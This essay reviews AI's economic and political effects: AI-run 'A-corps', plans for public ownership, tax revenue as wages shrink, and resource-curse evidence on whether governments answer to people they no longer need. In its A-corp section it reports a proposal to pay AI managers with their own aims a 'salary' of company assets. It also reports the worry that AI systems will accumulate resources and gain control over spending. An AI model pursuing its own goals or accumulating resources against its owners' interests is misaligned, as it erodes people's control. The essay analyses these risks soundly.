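Under present law, AI systems can't own property or make contracts in their own names. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that this will hold back growth, and proposes giving AGIs both rights. Delaware requires company directors to be natural persons, meaning humans. Wyoming and Tennessee have gone further than most states by recognising organisations that software can govern, originally with blockchain projects in mind.

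In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI would run. A single request might set dozens of copies of several companies' models to work, and if something goes wrong, a court needs to know which AI did it and who is responsible. An A-corp would address this problem by giving all those copies one legal identity.

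An A-corp is a company managed by an AI. Its owner registers it publicly and gives the AI a secure digital key, which lets the AI buy, sell, borrow and sign contracts for the company. The AI can also give helpers limited permissions, such as reading the accounts or spending up to $100. If the A-corp causes harm, its victims can sue it and take its assets. The AI then has less money and computing power to pursue its goals, which gives it a reason to be careful whether or not it feels anything. Owners would normally risk only what they invested. Arbel and colleagues think governments should eventually require AI agents that act in public to do so through an A-corp.

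People would formally own all of this, but the proposal also allows some control to pass to AI systems, as Millidge describes. An AI manager may have aims that differ from its owner's, and Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might sensibly pay it a "salary", meaning permission to use some of the company's assets for its own goals. Suppose a company makes $1 million a year, and would make $1.1 million if its AI could spend 5% of the profit as it liked. The owner would keep $1,045,000, and so gains by agreeing. If most owners reach the same conclusion, AI systems will direct a growing share of spending even though all the registered owners are human.

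Critics say A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues reply that the income from automation has to go somewhere, and that without A-corps there is a good chance it will go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. This is a reasonable answer about income, and the register could help with influence too, because it would record what each AI agent spent. But the political safeguards work only if governments still listen to voters, and the critics doubt that they will.

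Millidge wants the opposite policy. He would prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and would allow only agents that follow human instructions and have no long-term aims of their own. He sees little commercial reason to build any other kind. One respondent disagrees, arguing that an employee who can pursue a goal for years is worth more than one who can't.

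Assadi and Millidge may both be right, because they are concerned with different risks. If AIs own property, they have more to lose from a general breakdown of property rights, so a sudden seizure of human property becomes less likely. But they can also invest their earnings, so a slow dilution of human ownership becomes more likely. Another commenter would accept the dilution, arguing that sophisticated AIs may deserve a share of the future just as our children do. Someone challenged this by asking whether the commenter would give up their own possessions on the same grounds.

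### Plans to spread ownership

Several proposals would give ordinary people a larger stake before any of this happens. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts them by how much control over capital they give people, separately from how much money they provide. A universal basic income provides cash, but recipients influence companies only as voters, through the taxes and rules their government sets. With a public wealth fund, the state owns shares in companies, votes those shares, and collects dividends even if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves.

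| Plan | What people receive | Their say over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | Only through elections |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state votes the shares on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and dividends | Their own votes, if the shares carry any |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Particular machines and what they earn | They can redirect or stop the machines |
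| AI Homestead | Training, help in starting firms, access to compute | Over any business they manage to build |

The order isn't strict, because a democratic wealth fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of separate accounts, as Trammell and Ho point out. Someone with a tiny stake in every company, like the nurse with her $4, has little reason to vote carefully, whether she bought the stake or the government gave it to her. A fund with a large block of shares can afford a staff to study each company. It could also invest in private firms that aren't open to small savers.

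A public fund, however, gives the votes to politicians. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, complains that every current American proposal would have the government hold the equity. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the major AI companies to put half their stock into a public fund, and the federal government already owns 10% of Intel. The size of the stake matters as much as who holds it. If the shares carry ordinary votes, a fund with half the stock can block almost anything, while the other shareholders can outvote a 10% holder whenever they agree.

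People could also buy shares with a basic income. Trammell and Ho say a government might hand out capital instead because people may save too little, and because widespread ownership protects even those who own nothing from a few very rich owners. Both reasons also count against letting people sell their shares freely. If half of them sold in the first year, they would have received only a one-off payment, and the buyers would hold the votes that came with those shares.

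*Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (Girishankar, 2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes an AI Homestead plan with a "wages-to-wealth ladder" of training, labour mobility, new businesses, community access to compute, and treating data as an asset. This could give people more direct control than owning shares does, since someone who runs her own firm decides what it makes. But the ladder starts with a wage, so the plan suits an economy in which AI still complements workers, and would do much less for people whose pay had already collapsed.

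Kill switches are the strangest of these ideas, and Trammell and Ho admit that they sound cartoonish. Each citizen would own a valuable piece of equipment fitted with a device that could redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. Most of the other plans replace a worker's income, but this one would also replace her ability to strike, because the factory would stop if enough owners switched off their machines. Trammell and Ho warn that the risks would be immense if the equipment were critical infrastructure. A hospital, for example, would need assurance that the owners couldn't cut off its power.

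## What happens to government revenue when wages shrink

Most plans to hand out income or capital need a government with money to spend, and governments raise much of that money by taxing work. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes made up 84% of American federal revenue, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report by Price and Suresh (2026) for the research organisation RAND. People also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of businesses they own, so the report isn't quite right to describe both taxes as coming from labour income.

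Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate that labour provides about three quarters of federal revenue. By their figures, payroll taxes bring in about 36% and individual income taxes about 49%, and leaving out the roughly one fifth of income tax that comes from business and investment income gives 75%. This still includes tax on retirement income, which people would keep paying for some time if jobs disappeared. Wenger (2026), in a shorter RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, gives about two-thirds. The brief may leave out retirement income, which could explain the gap of around 8 points. If so, two-thirds is the better guide to how much revenue depends on people having jobs.

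Many other rich countries also have a value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect on most of what people buy. The United States has no federal VAT, although its states charge sales taxes. VAT makes a government less directly dependent on wages, but most people still pay it out of what they earn. Most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, tax labour considerably more heavily than capital, according to *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, an analysis by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues for the Windfall Trust. So when income moves from wages to profits, governments usually collect less of it.

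### When income moves from wages to profits

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and workers receive 60 of it. The government takes 25% of labour income and 12.5% of capital income, so it collects 15 from workers and 5 from owners, or 20 in total. If the labour share halves and output stays the same, the government collects 7.5 from workers and 8.75 from owners, or 16.25. Output would have to grow by about 23% to bring revenue back to 20, which takes more than ten years at 2% a year. If wages disappeared, revenue would fall to 12.5, and output would have to grow by 60% to restore it.

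The example's rates are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. At first sight, American tax law doesn't look especially generous to capital. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) gives top federal rates of 37% on labour income, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. A company that makes $100 pays $21, and if its shareholders then paid 23.8% on the other $79, the government would collect about $40, slightly more than the $37 it takes from $100 of wages at the top rate.

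In practice the government collects much less, because many shareholders pay later or not at all. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold a lot of stock, other owners owe nothing on a gain until they sell, and heirs can often avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. New equipment also gets generous tax treatment. After allowing for most of this, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, assume that the government would collect 15% of the extra capital income from AI. By comparison, the top fifth of American households pays an average of 25.9% on all its income.

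The loss of revenue also depends on whose wages disappear. Wenger's brief cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. These people pay high tax rates on high incomes, so the government loses more when AI replaces one of them than when it replaces a cashier. Income tax receipts could instead rise if AI made the best-paid lawyers even better paid.

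### What the simulations find

Price and Suresh simulated an economy in which AI displaces all human labour and another in which it displaces 10% of the workforce. In both, they varied whether the displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell AI at roughly what it costs to run.

When firms charge monopoly prices, most of the pay that workers lose becomes profit. The government can tax that profit, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. When AI is cheap and widely available, firms use it to undercut each other, so much of the lost pay turns into lower prices instead, which leaves little profit to tax. New jobs help a great deal in the long run, but Price and Suresh estimate that even if displaced workers eventually found jobs at similar pay, the shock to revenue would be as large as in a recession.

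Dynan and colleagues are more optimistic, mainly because AI in their scenarios adds income on top of what people already earn. They estimated how much four AI boom scenarios would reduce US federal debt over thirty years if Congress passed no new laws in response.

| What AI does | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Effect on debt after 30 years |
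|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all incomes | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Raises inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Destroys some jobs and creates others | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Displaces many workers for good | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

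Without the boom, debt would rise from 101% of GDP to 175%, so it still rises in every scenario, but by less. In the last row, growth gets twice the boost it gets in the second row, but government debt is no lower, because all the extra income goes to capital. If some of that income had gone to the wages of the top fifth, debt would have been lower by 94% of GDP instead of 49%.

Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 points of improvement in the first scenario, while government spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30. Existing Social Security pensions, for instance, rise with prices, so they fall behind when wages grow faster. Congress may not let revenue and spending shift in this way. Dynan and colleagues point out that federal revenue and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes have shown no long-term trend relative to GDP, and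 that the improvement could be partly an illusion.

The estimates also include no new help for people who lose their jobs. For the row with a 2% fall in workers, Dynan and colleagues assumed that the remaining workers would make up the lost output, so they reused the debt figure from the row above. The matching figures therefore aren't separate evidence that job losses are harmless.

Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, projected that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, about 3.3% more than the official forecast. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), so the shift towards capital costs the government about half of the revenue it would otherwise gain. The forecast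 deficit for 2030 is $2.2 trillion, about ten times the projected $216 billion.

### Whether revenue would fall at all

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* argues that this concern is overstated. ITIF calculated how far labour's share of income would have to fall before the government collected fewer dollars than it does now, starting from a share of 57% and revenue of $4.7 trillion. Normal growth would raise revenue to about $4.9 trillion in a year, so labour's share would have to drop to about 52% within that year to cancel the increase. To keep revenue below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%. ITIF says this "borders on implausible", because the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

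The calculation overstates the loss of revenue because it subtracts the tax on lost wages without adding any tax on the profits that replace them. In the calculation, a 36-point fall in labour's share, from 57% to 21%, is just enough to cancel ten years of growth. If taxes on profits made up for half the loss, and nothing else changed, cancelling that growth would take a fall of about 72 points, which is more than labour's whole share. Revenue in dollars would then be higher than today even if nobody earned a wage.

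But collecting as many dollars as ten years ago is a very low standard. ITIF's growth rate is a little over 4% a year, roughly the American economy's average from 2004 to 2024, including inflation. At that rate, the economy would be about 50% larger after ten years. A government that still collected $4.7 trillion would be taking a share of the economy's income about a third smaller than before, while its bills for soldiers' pay, pensions and hospitals had all risen. Price and Suresh compare revenue with the tax that displaced workers' pay would have brought in, which is much closer to what a finance ministry needs to know.

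The two sides also disagree about growth and jobs. ITIF assumes the economy keeps growing at its usual rate regardless of what happens to wages, and expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier technologies. The RAND simulations include falling prices and workers who never find another job.

The history ITIF describes is a weak guide to how fast the labour share could fall if AI progress continues. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, includes an extreme scenario in which the labour share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030 while growth reaches 15% a year. At the tax rates in the example above, that drop would cut revenue from 20% to about 18% of output, but one year of 15% growth would more than make up the lost revenue.

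The same is true of Tabarrok's most dramatic case, in which ten years of 10% annual growth bring labour's share down to 22.9%. At those tax rates, an economy that started at 100 would then yield about 40 in revenue. The transfer that keeps workers on their old path would cost about 14, leaving 26 for everything else. Without AI, and with growth of 2% a year, total revenue would be about 24. A government could therefore cope with a very large fall in the labour share as long as AI also produced a boom and the government could still tax the gains. A smaller fall without a boom, like the American one so far, would be harder to manage.

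### When the gains turn into lower prices

Lower prices help shoppers but can reduce government revenue. If the 30 that workers lose in wages in the example goes into lower prices instead of profits, the economy makes as many goods as before, but they sell for 70. Workers now receive 30 and owners still receive 40, so the government collects 7.5 from workers and 5 from owners, for a total of 12.5.

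The fall in revenue is less severe than it looks because the government also pays lower prices. If everything costs 30% less, 12.5 buys what almost 18 used to buy, which is more than the 16.25 the government would have collected if the lost wages had become profits. But the prices of the things it buys would not all fall at the same rate. AI may greatly reduce the cost of processing benefit claims but have much less effect on the cost of land for a new hospital.

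The government would still owe the same amount on its existing debt. US federal debt is about equal to a year's GDP. In the example, a debt of 100 would rise from 100% of output to 143% without any new borrowing. At 4% interest, annual payments of 4 would take 32% of revenue instead of 20%. Price and Suresh suggest using monetary or fiscal policy to keep total spending in the economy from falling, but cautiously, because spending borrowed money would add to the debt.

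### Jobs lost here, profits booked elsewhere

Countries that buy AI from abroad have a bigger problem, because they can lose tax on wages without gaining tax on the AI provider's profits. For example, a furniture maker in Portugal might employ 40 office workers at €30,000 a year each, or €1.2 million in total. At a tax rate of 25%, the government collects €300,000 from their pay. If the furniture maker replaces them with an American AI service that costs €400,000 a year, its profit rises by €800,000. If Portugal taxes that at 20%, it collects €160,000, a little over half of what it lost. It may also have to support 40 people who are out of work.

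Portugal normally can't tax the American company's profit on the €400,000, because countries mostly tax companies where they are based and record their profits, not where their customers live. If other furniture makers automate too and competition forces them all to pass their savings on to customers, the €160,000 disappears as well. Portugal then loses the jobs and collects no new tax on profits, although it gets a little back in VAT when customers spend the money that cheaper furniture saves them.

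The United States wouldn't necessarily collect the tax either. An AI company can transfer the rights to its models and software, its most valuable assets, to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The rest of the company then pays the subsidiary to use them, which moves the profit there. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that digital companies already avoid tax in similar ways. They also expect the gap between a few rich countries and the rest to widen, because those few are home to nearly all the leading AI developers.

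Ieong and colleagues simulated these losses for an average OECD country in six scenarios. The scenarios account for lower taxes on capital, profits that go abroad and gains that reach people as lower prices. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat under the most favourable assumptions and falls by up to 15% under the least favourable. With modest support for displaced workers, the government's finances worsen by up to 28%. Individual countries could do better or worse, depending on their taxes and whether they sell or buy AI.

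### Who can avoid each tax

Governments tax labour partly because they think workers are less likely than capital to move away, as Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* explains. Any replacement tax has to fall on something that is also unlikely to move, or on someone who can't easily avoid paying.

Consumption taxes do fairly well by this test. A Portuguese family buys most of what it needs in Portugal, wherever the seller records its profits. Korinek and Lockwood recommend that consumption taxes gradually replace taxes on labour. They would tax AI services that people buy for themselves, but not AI that firms use in production, to avoid discouraging investment. Poor families spend more of their income than rich ones, so an ordinary consumption tax takes a larger share of their income. A government could instead tax each person's income minus their savings, with higher rates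 for bigger spenders.

Rich people can still put off a consumption tax by saving, and companies don't pay it on what they reinvest, which could become a serious weakness. In Korinek and Suh's model, rising investment cuts consumption from about 78% of output to 44% once machines can do everything. To keep collecting a fifth of output, a government would have to raise its consumption tax from about 26% to 45%. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AI systems run their own companies and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Neither consumption taxes nor ordinary profit taxes would then raise much, and governments might have to tax the resources those systems accumulate.

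Higher taxes on capital would reach more of the income from AI. ITEP's *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026) lists stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations among the options for Congress. Even OpenAI has called for taxes on AI-driven returns to capital, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. But investors can put off capital gains tax by holding on to their shares, and multinationals can move their profits to countries with lower taxes. ITIF says that higher taxes on capital would also make AI research and equipment less profitable, so companies might invest less in them.

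Some capital is much harder to move. Fortune (2026) reports that Loudoun County in Virginia lowered the tax burden on its residents in 2025, partly because of property taxes from data centres. A company can't easily move a finished data centre, although it can build the next one in another county. Korinek and Lockwood would focus taxes on economic rents, or returns above what it takes to get someone to invest. A tax on the value of bare land, for instance, doesn't reduce the amount of land. Monopoly profits from AI are also rents, and taxing them needn't discourage investment, but companies can still record them in another country.

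A token tax tries to deal with that problem by taxing AI where people use it. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. Under a 10% tax, an AI company would owe a country's government ten cents for every dollar it billed to users there. Irwin and colleagues want the firms that rent out computing power to check the token count, since an AI company could misreport it. If that check failed, the tax office could charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors could examine the system.

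Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers has no bill to tax, and Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. The tax would also miss most of the AI that replaces workers, because Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt sales to businesses. The furniture maker would therefore pay no tax on the service that replaced its office staff. Without the exemption, the tax would raise more money, but it would make Portuguese furniture more expensive than furniture from countries without the tax.

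The AI industry is also still too small for taxes on it to replace taxes on labour. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and notes that even a 100% tax on it wouldn't cover the current federal deficit. It also warns that taxing AI would push its development offshore. That is a good objection to taxing chips or data centres, but a weaker one to taxing consumption, because a developer that moved abroad would still owe tax on its sales at home.

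Tax reform may be harder politically than economically. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?*, Ansell (2026) describes the response to his published ideas for reforming British taxes, which included ways to pay for public services if AI erodes the tax base. Newspapers and angry pensioners focused on a minor proposal that the wealthiest pensioners still in work should pay slightly more, and hardly anyone discussed AI. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, argues that governments shouldn't design taxes around the most extreme forecasts and should prefer reforms that make sense whatever AI does. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't justify delay. Ieong and colleagues warn that countries that put off reform until mass job losses arrive could face austerity, inflation or default.

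Public stakes in AI companies avoid some of these difficulties. A shareholder owns part of a company's profits whichever subsidiary records them, so Portugal could share in the success of American AI companies by buying their stock. If the companies held back dividends, the shares would normally be worth more, and the government could sell some. Korinek and Lockwood like that the returns would grow automatically if AI transformed the economy and stay modest if it didn't.

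The main obstacle is cost. In the example, revenue fell by 3.75 when the labour share halved. To replace that with a 5% annual return, the government would need a fund worth 75, or three quarters of a year's output. It would have to buy most of the shares while wages still brought in enough tax to pay for them. Having the fund would also make the government less dependent on its taxpayers.

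## Whether governments still answer to people they do not need

For most of history, rulers have needed people to pay taxes, fight, staff offices and obey the law, so people could ask for something in return. The sociologist Charles Tilly explained much of European history this way in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Kings needed money and men for their wars, and their subjects often resisted. Rulers crushed some of this resistance, but they also bargained, and over the centuries the bargains gave people courts, parliaments and rights they could hold the state to.

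AI could give governments a substitute for each of these contributions. People would then lose the bargaining power the contributions give them, though probably not all at once.

### What governments need from people

If wages shrink, governments will have to raise more of their money from companies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects governments to make a deal with the AI industry to replace the lost income tax, which would give the industry a large say in public spending. Suppose ten million workers each pay $10,000 a year in tax. The government loses almost nothing if one of them emigrates, but it loses a lot of revenue if it makes all of them poorer. If five AI companies pay the same $100 billion in equal shares instead, each can threaten to take a fifth of it abroad, so the government has to please five companies rather than ten million workers.

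Soldiers have a different kind of leverage, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside during a coup. The number of soldiers a ruler needs depends on the weapons. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, takes an example from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else from their chariots. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread out and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse this, because a ruler who needs 200 loyal drone operators instead of 50,000 loyal soldiers has far fewer people to keep happy.

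Officials can also refuse orders. Today, a minister who wants to cut off his opponents' benefits needs clerks to close the files, and some will delay, object or call a journalist. Software could close every file overnight. Developers could build it to reject unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened clerk would, but this protects people only if the minister can't have it changed.

Finally, governments need most people to obey the law most of the time, since they can't police everyone. Carvalho, drawing on work by Acemoglu and Robinson, writes that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Workers can't stop a factory by striking if robots run it. AI also makes unrest easier to suppress. Carvalho cites some evidence of this from Beraja and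 colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it.

How much people gained from being needed is easy to exaggerate. Mass schooling is a common example, on the theory that states wanted productive workers and capable soldiers. But in her 2022 article *Education or Indoctrination?*, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that countries in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government built up schools in the rebel provinces to teach obedience, not as a concession.

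In Paglayan's account, the government still needed these people, but more for their compliance than their skills. Schooling is therefore weaker evidence of popular bargaining power than it seems. Her findings also complicate the prediction that governments will close schools once they no longer need workers. A government that fears unrest might keep schools open and change what they teach, unless surveillance can prevent unrest at lower cost.

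### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's general theory is that powerful organisations look after people for two reasons: people make money for them and can affect whether they stay in power. States build schools, roads and fair courts because these raise the taxes they can collect later. If AI earns the money instead, companies and states lose the first reason.

Drago and Laine accept that parents will always want human teachers, but argue that somebody also has to fund the schools. If parents have no wages and the government gains nothing from educated children, there may be nobody able and willing to pay the teachers.

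They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", in which many countries rich in oil or minerals have poor people and bad governments. They expect the AI version to be worse. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, while AI could replace those people too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to invest in other industries and the people who work in them, as Saudi Arabia has begun to do.

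Drago and Laine suggest using governments' sources of revenue as a warning sign. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The measure is useful but crude. Revenue from company taxes would also rise if a government closed loopholes, and that would be little evidence that it had stopped listening to voters.

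Oil money doesn't always leave people poor. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

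Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan spent money on the population because he had reason to fear a revolt. Cheap surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove that fear, so autocrats made rich by AI would have less reason to be generous. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse.

Carvalho imagines a more extreme case, in which the rich no longer depend on other people's work. Feudal lords exploited their peasants but depended on them, and on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. With capable robots, a rich family could convert its car factory to make household robots, grow its own food and withdraw from everyone else. The family would no longer buy or sell anything, so the government would have no transactions to tax. Rich families would also have no material reason to support a basic income.

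Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. It seems especially unlikely that a family would stop trading altogether, because it would have to make its own computer chips and medicines and would be much poorer than a family that bought them. He allows that rich families might trade among themselves instead, which is more plausible but would still give governments something to tax.

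### The evidence from oil states

The oil comparison is useful because researchers can check it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, the country's earlier score and several other differences. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Angola or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's score by 1.5 points.

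Exports of food and other crops had no such harmful effect. This fits the theory well, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers rather than the government.

Ross also tried to find out how oil hinders democracy. If low taxes were the reason, controlling for taxes should remove much of oil's apparent effect, but it reduced the effect by only 17%. Controlling for government spending reduced it by 7%, and controlling for military spending by 6%. The results are consistent with rulers using oil money to avoid taxing people and to buy support, but these measures leave most of the effect unexplained. His tax measure also combines taxes on people with taxes on company profits, so it can't be used to tell whether a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would behave like an oil state.

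*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) describes more direct evidence about taxes, from an experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers in a "taxation" group monitored their officials more than those in a "windfall" group. People seem to watch a government more closely when they think it is spending their money.

It is hard to isolate oil's effect by comparing different countries, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many other ways. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared countries with themselves over time, using data going back to 1800. They asked, for instance, whether Venezuela became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource wealth grew. Nineteen seemed to become more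 democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests on up to 163 countries also showed no sign that resource wealth makes countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. The first is that oil countries need to be compared with countries without oil. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more democratic. The change in oil countries therefore doesn't show that oil was harmless, because they might have become even more democratic without it.

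Their second objection is that most of the two centuries provide little evidence about oil. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, and their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one study. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it.

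The reply is convincing about when the change came, but less so about the size of oil's effect. Andersen and Ross find that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if they assume the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume it came in 1984. They think both figures are too low, because the models combine democracies with autocracies and oil mainly affects autocracies. The pattern also comes largely from one period, when many dictatorships fell but those with oil usually survived.

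Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on democracy, civil liberties or political rights. Ross, who is not neutral in this debate, cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a harmful effect overall. On balance, the evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that since about 1980 oil has helped existing autocracies last. It gives much less support to the claim that oil turns democracies into autocracies.

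Oil seems to have become politically harmful when governments took over profits that had gone to private companies. In a study of five former Soviet states that Ross describes, oil likewise weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. AI profits today go mostly to private companies, as oil profits once did. A large public stake in those companies would give people more income, but it would also make their government more like that of an oil state after nationalisation.

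### What Norway shows

Norway is the usual counterexample, because its government owns a huge oil fund and still answers to voters. Drago and Laine put the fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. They quote Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised the finance ministry and doubts that other countries can easily copy this success. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an effective bureaucracy, little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinized the government.

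Other studies support Holden's explanation. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of countries that had similar histories but no oil boom. Oil made most of the 12 less democratic in the long run, but not those where democracy had been strong beforehand.

*Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2016) examines how political systems respond to changes in the price of a country's main export, which most countries are too small to influence. Higher prices had no effect on the political system in democracies and almost none in the most secure autocracies. In less secure autocracies, they made the government more repressive. In Kazakhstan, one of the paper's examples, the president tightened the rules for political parties in 2002, after the oil price had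 doubled in three years, and the number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight.

Caselli and Tesei argue that a windfall makes power more valuable to rulers and gives them money to keep it. AI revenue could do both. But where power already changes hands through fair elections, a modest windfall may not be enough to make a ruler risk ending them.

Norway's wealth may have helped as well. Ross estimated how discovering oil worth $10 billion a year would affect a country of twenty million people. With an income of $800 a person, the country would lose 0.93 points on his ten-point scale, but with an income of $8,000 it would lose only 0.16. Established democracies tend to be rich, so it's hard to tell how much of the protection comes from institutions and how much from money.

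Even where institutions are strong, windfall revenue may make elections less effective at removing bad officials. Ross reviews seven studies of regions and towns in democracies and partial democracies, including the United States, Brazil and India. All seven found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, extra money from the central government also attracted less educated candidates for mayor and led to more corruption.

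Norway is also a much milder test than AI would be. If oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, most still comes from other sources, and the state relies on Norwegians to staff its army, hospitals and tax offices. Norway shows that an established democracy can survive when its government needs people's taxes somewhat less, but there is no example yet of a government that needs neither their taxes nor their work.

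### When everyone depends on the state

State payments are the obvious way to replace lost wages, but they change a government's financial interest in its people. If a worker pays $12,500 a year in tax, the government has a financial reason to keep her healthy, because it loses that money if she is ill for a year. If she instead lives on a state payment of $20,000, the government saves money by paying her less. It may still treat her just as well, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

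State payments also give the government power over the people who depend on them. A worker who criticises the president can usually keep her job or find another employer, but someone whose whole income comes from the state has nowhere else to turn and may decide to keep quiet. Making the economy serve people then depends on making the government serve them, at a time when the government needs them less.

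Oil states show that this can happen even when the payments are generous. According to case studies cited by Ross (2001), the governments of Saudi Arabia and Libya used oil money to reduce demands for democracy. In Kuwait and Qatar, oil made rulers less accountable to the merchants. The reverse happened in Jordan in the 1980s, when a fall in foreign aid and in money from workers abroad led to stronger demands for representation. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted the general rule. He saw little evidence that taxes had ever led people in the Middle East to demand democracy, though harsh taxes had often led them to revolt.

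If officials decide who qualifies for government payments, they can punish a critic by stopping her money. If every adult receives the same amount by law, the government can't easily punish one person, and a general cut would anger almost every voter. Income from shares or savings would also help, because the state couldn't simply stop it. None of this protects people from a government that can ignore both the courts and the voters.

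### Votes without work

A natural objection is that votes don't depend on economic usefulness. A retired cleaner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and if most people have no job, a party that abandons them will lose. Mass unemployment might even make voters more united, since so many would want the same thing. Drago and Laine partly accept this. They give people's influence over who holds power as the second reason rulers look after them, and losing wages doesn't eliminate that influence.

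Pensioners are the best evidence that needing people's labour isn't the only reason governments listen to them. Most pensioners no longer work, and their pensions and healthcare cost governments a great deal, yet politicians are often afraid to upset them. The anger over Ansell's minor proposal to tax the wealthiest working pensioners in Britain suggests how well they can defend their incomes.

Pensioners show that a large minority can keep its political power without working, but they don't show that everyone could. They live in countries that still need most other adults to work. Those workers have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves, so they have their own reasons to defend pensions. Many pensioners also paid contributions for decades and can say that they earned the money. Someone who has never had a job, because there were none, couldn't make that argument.

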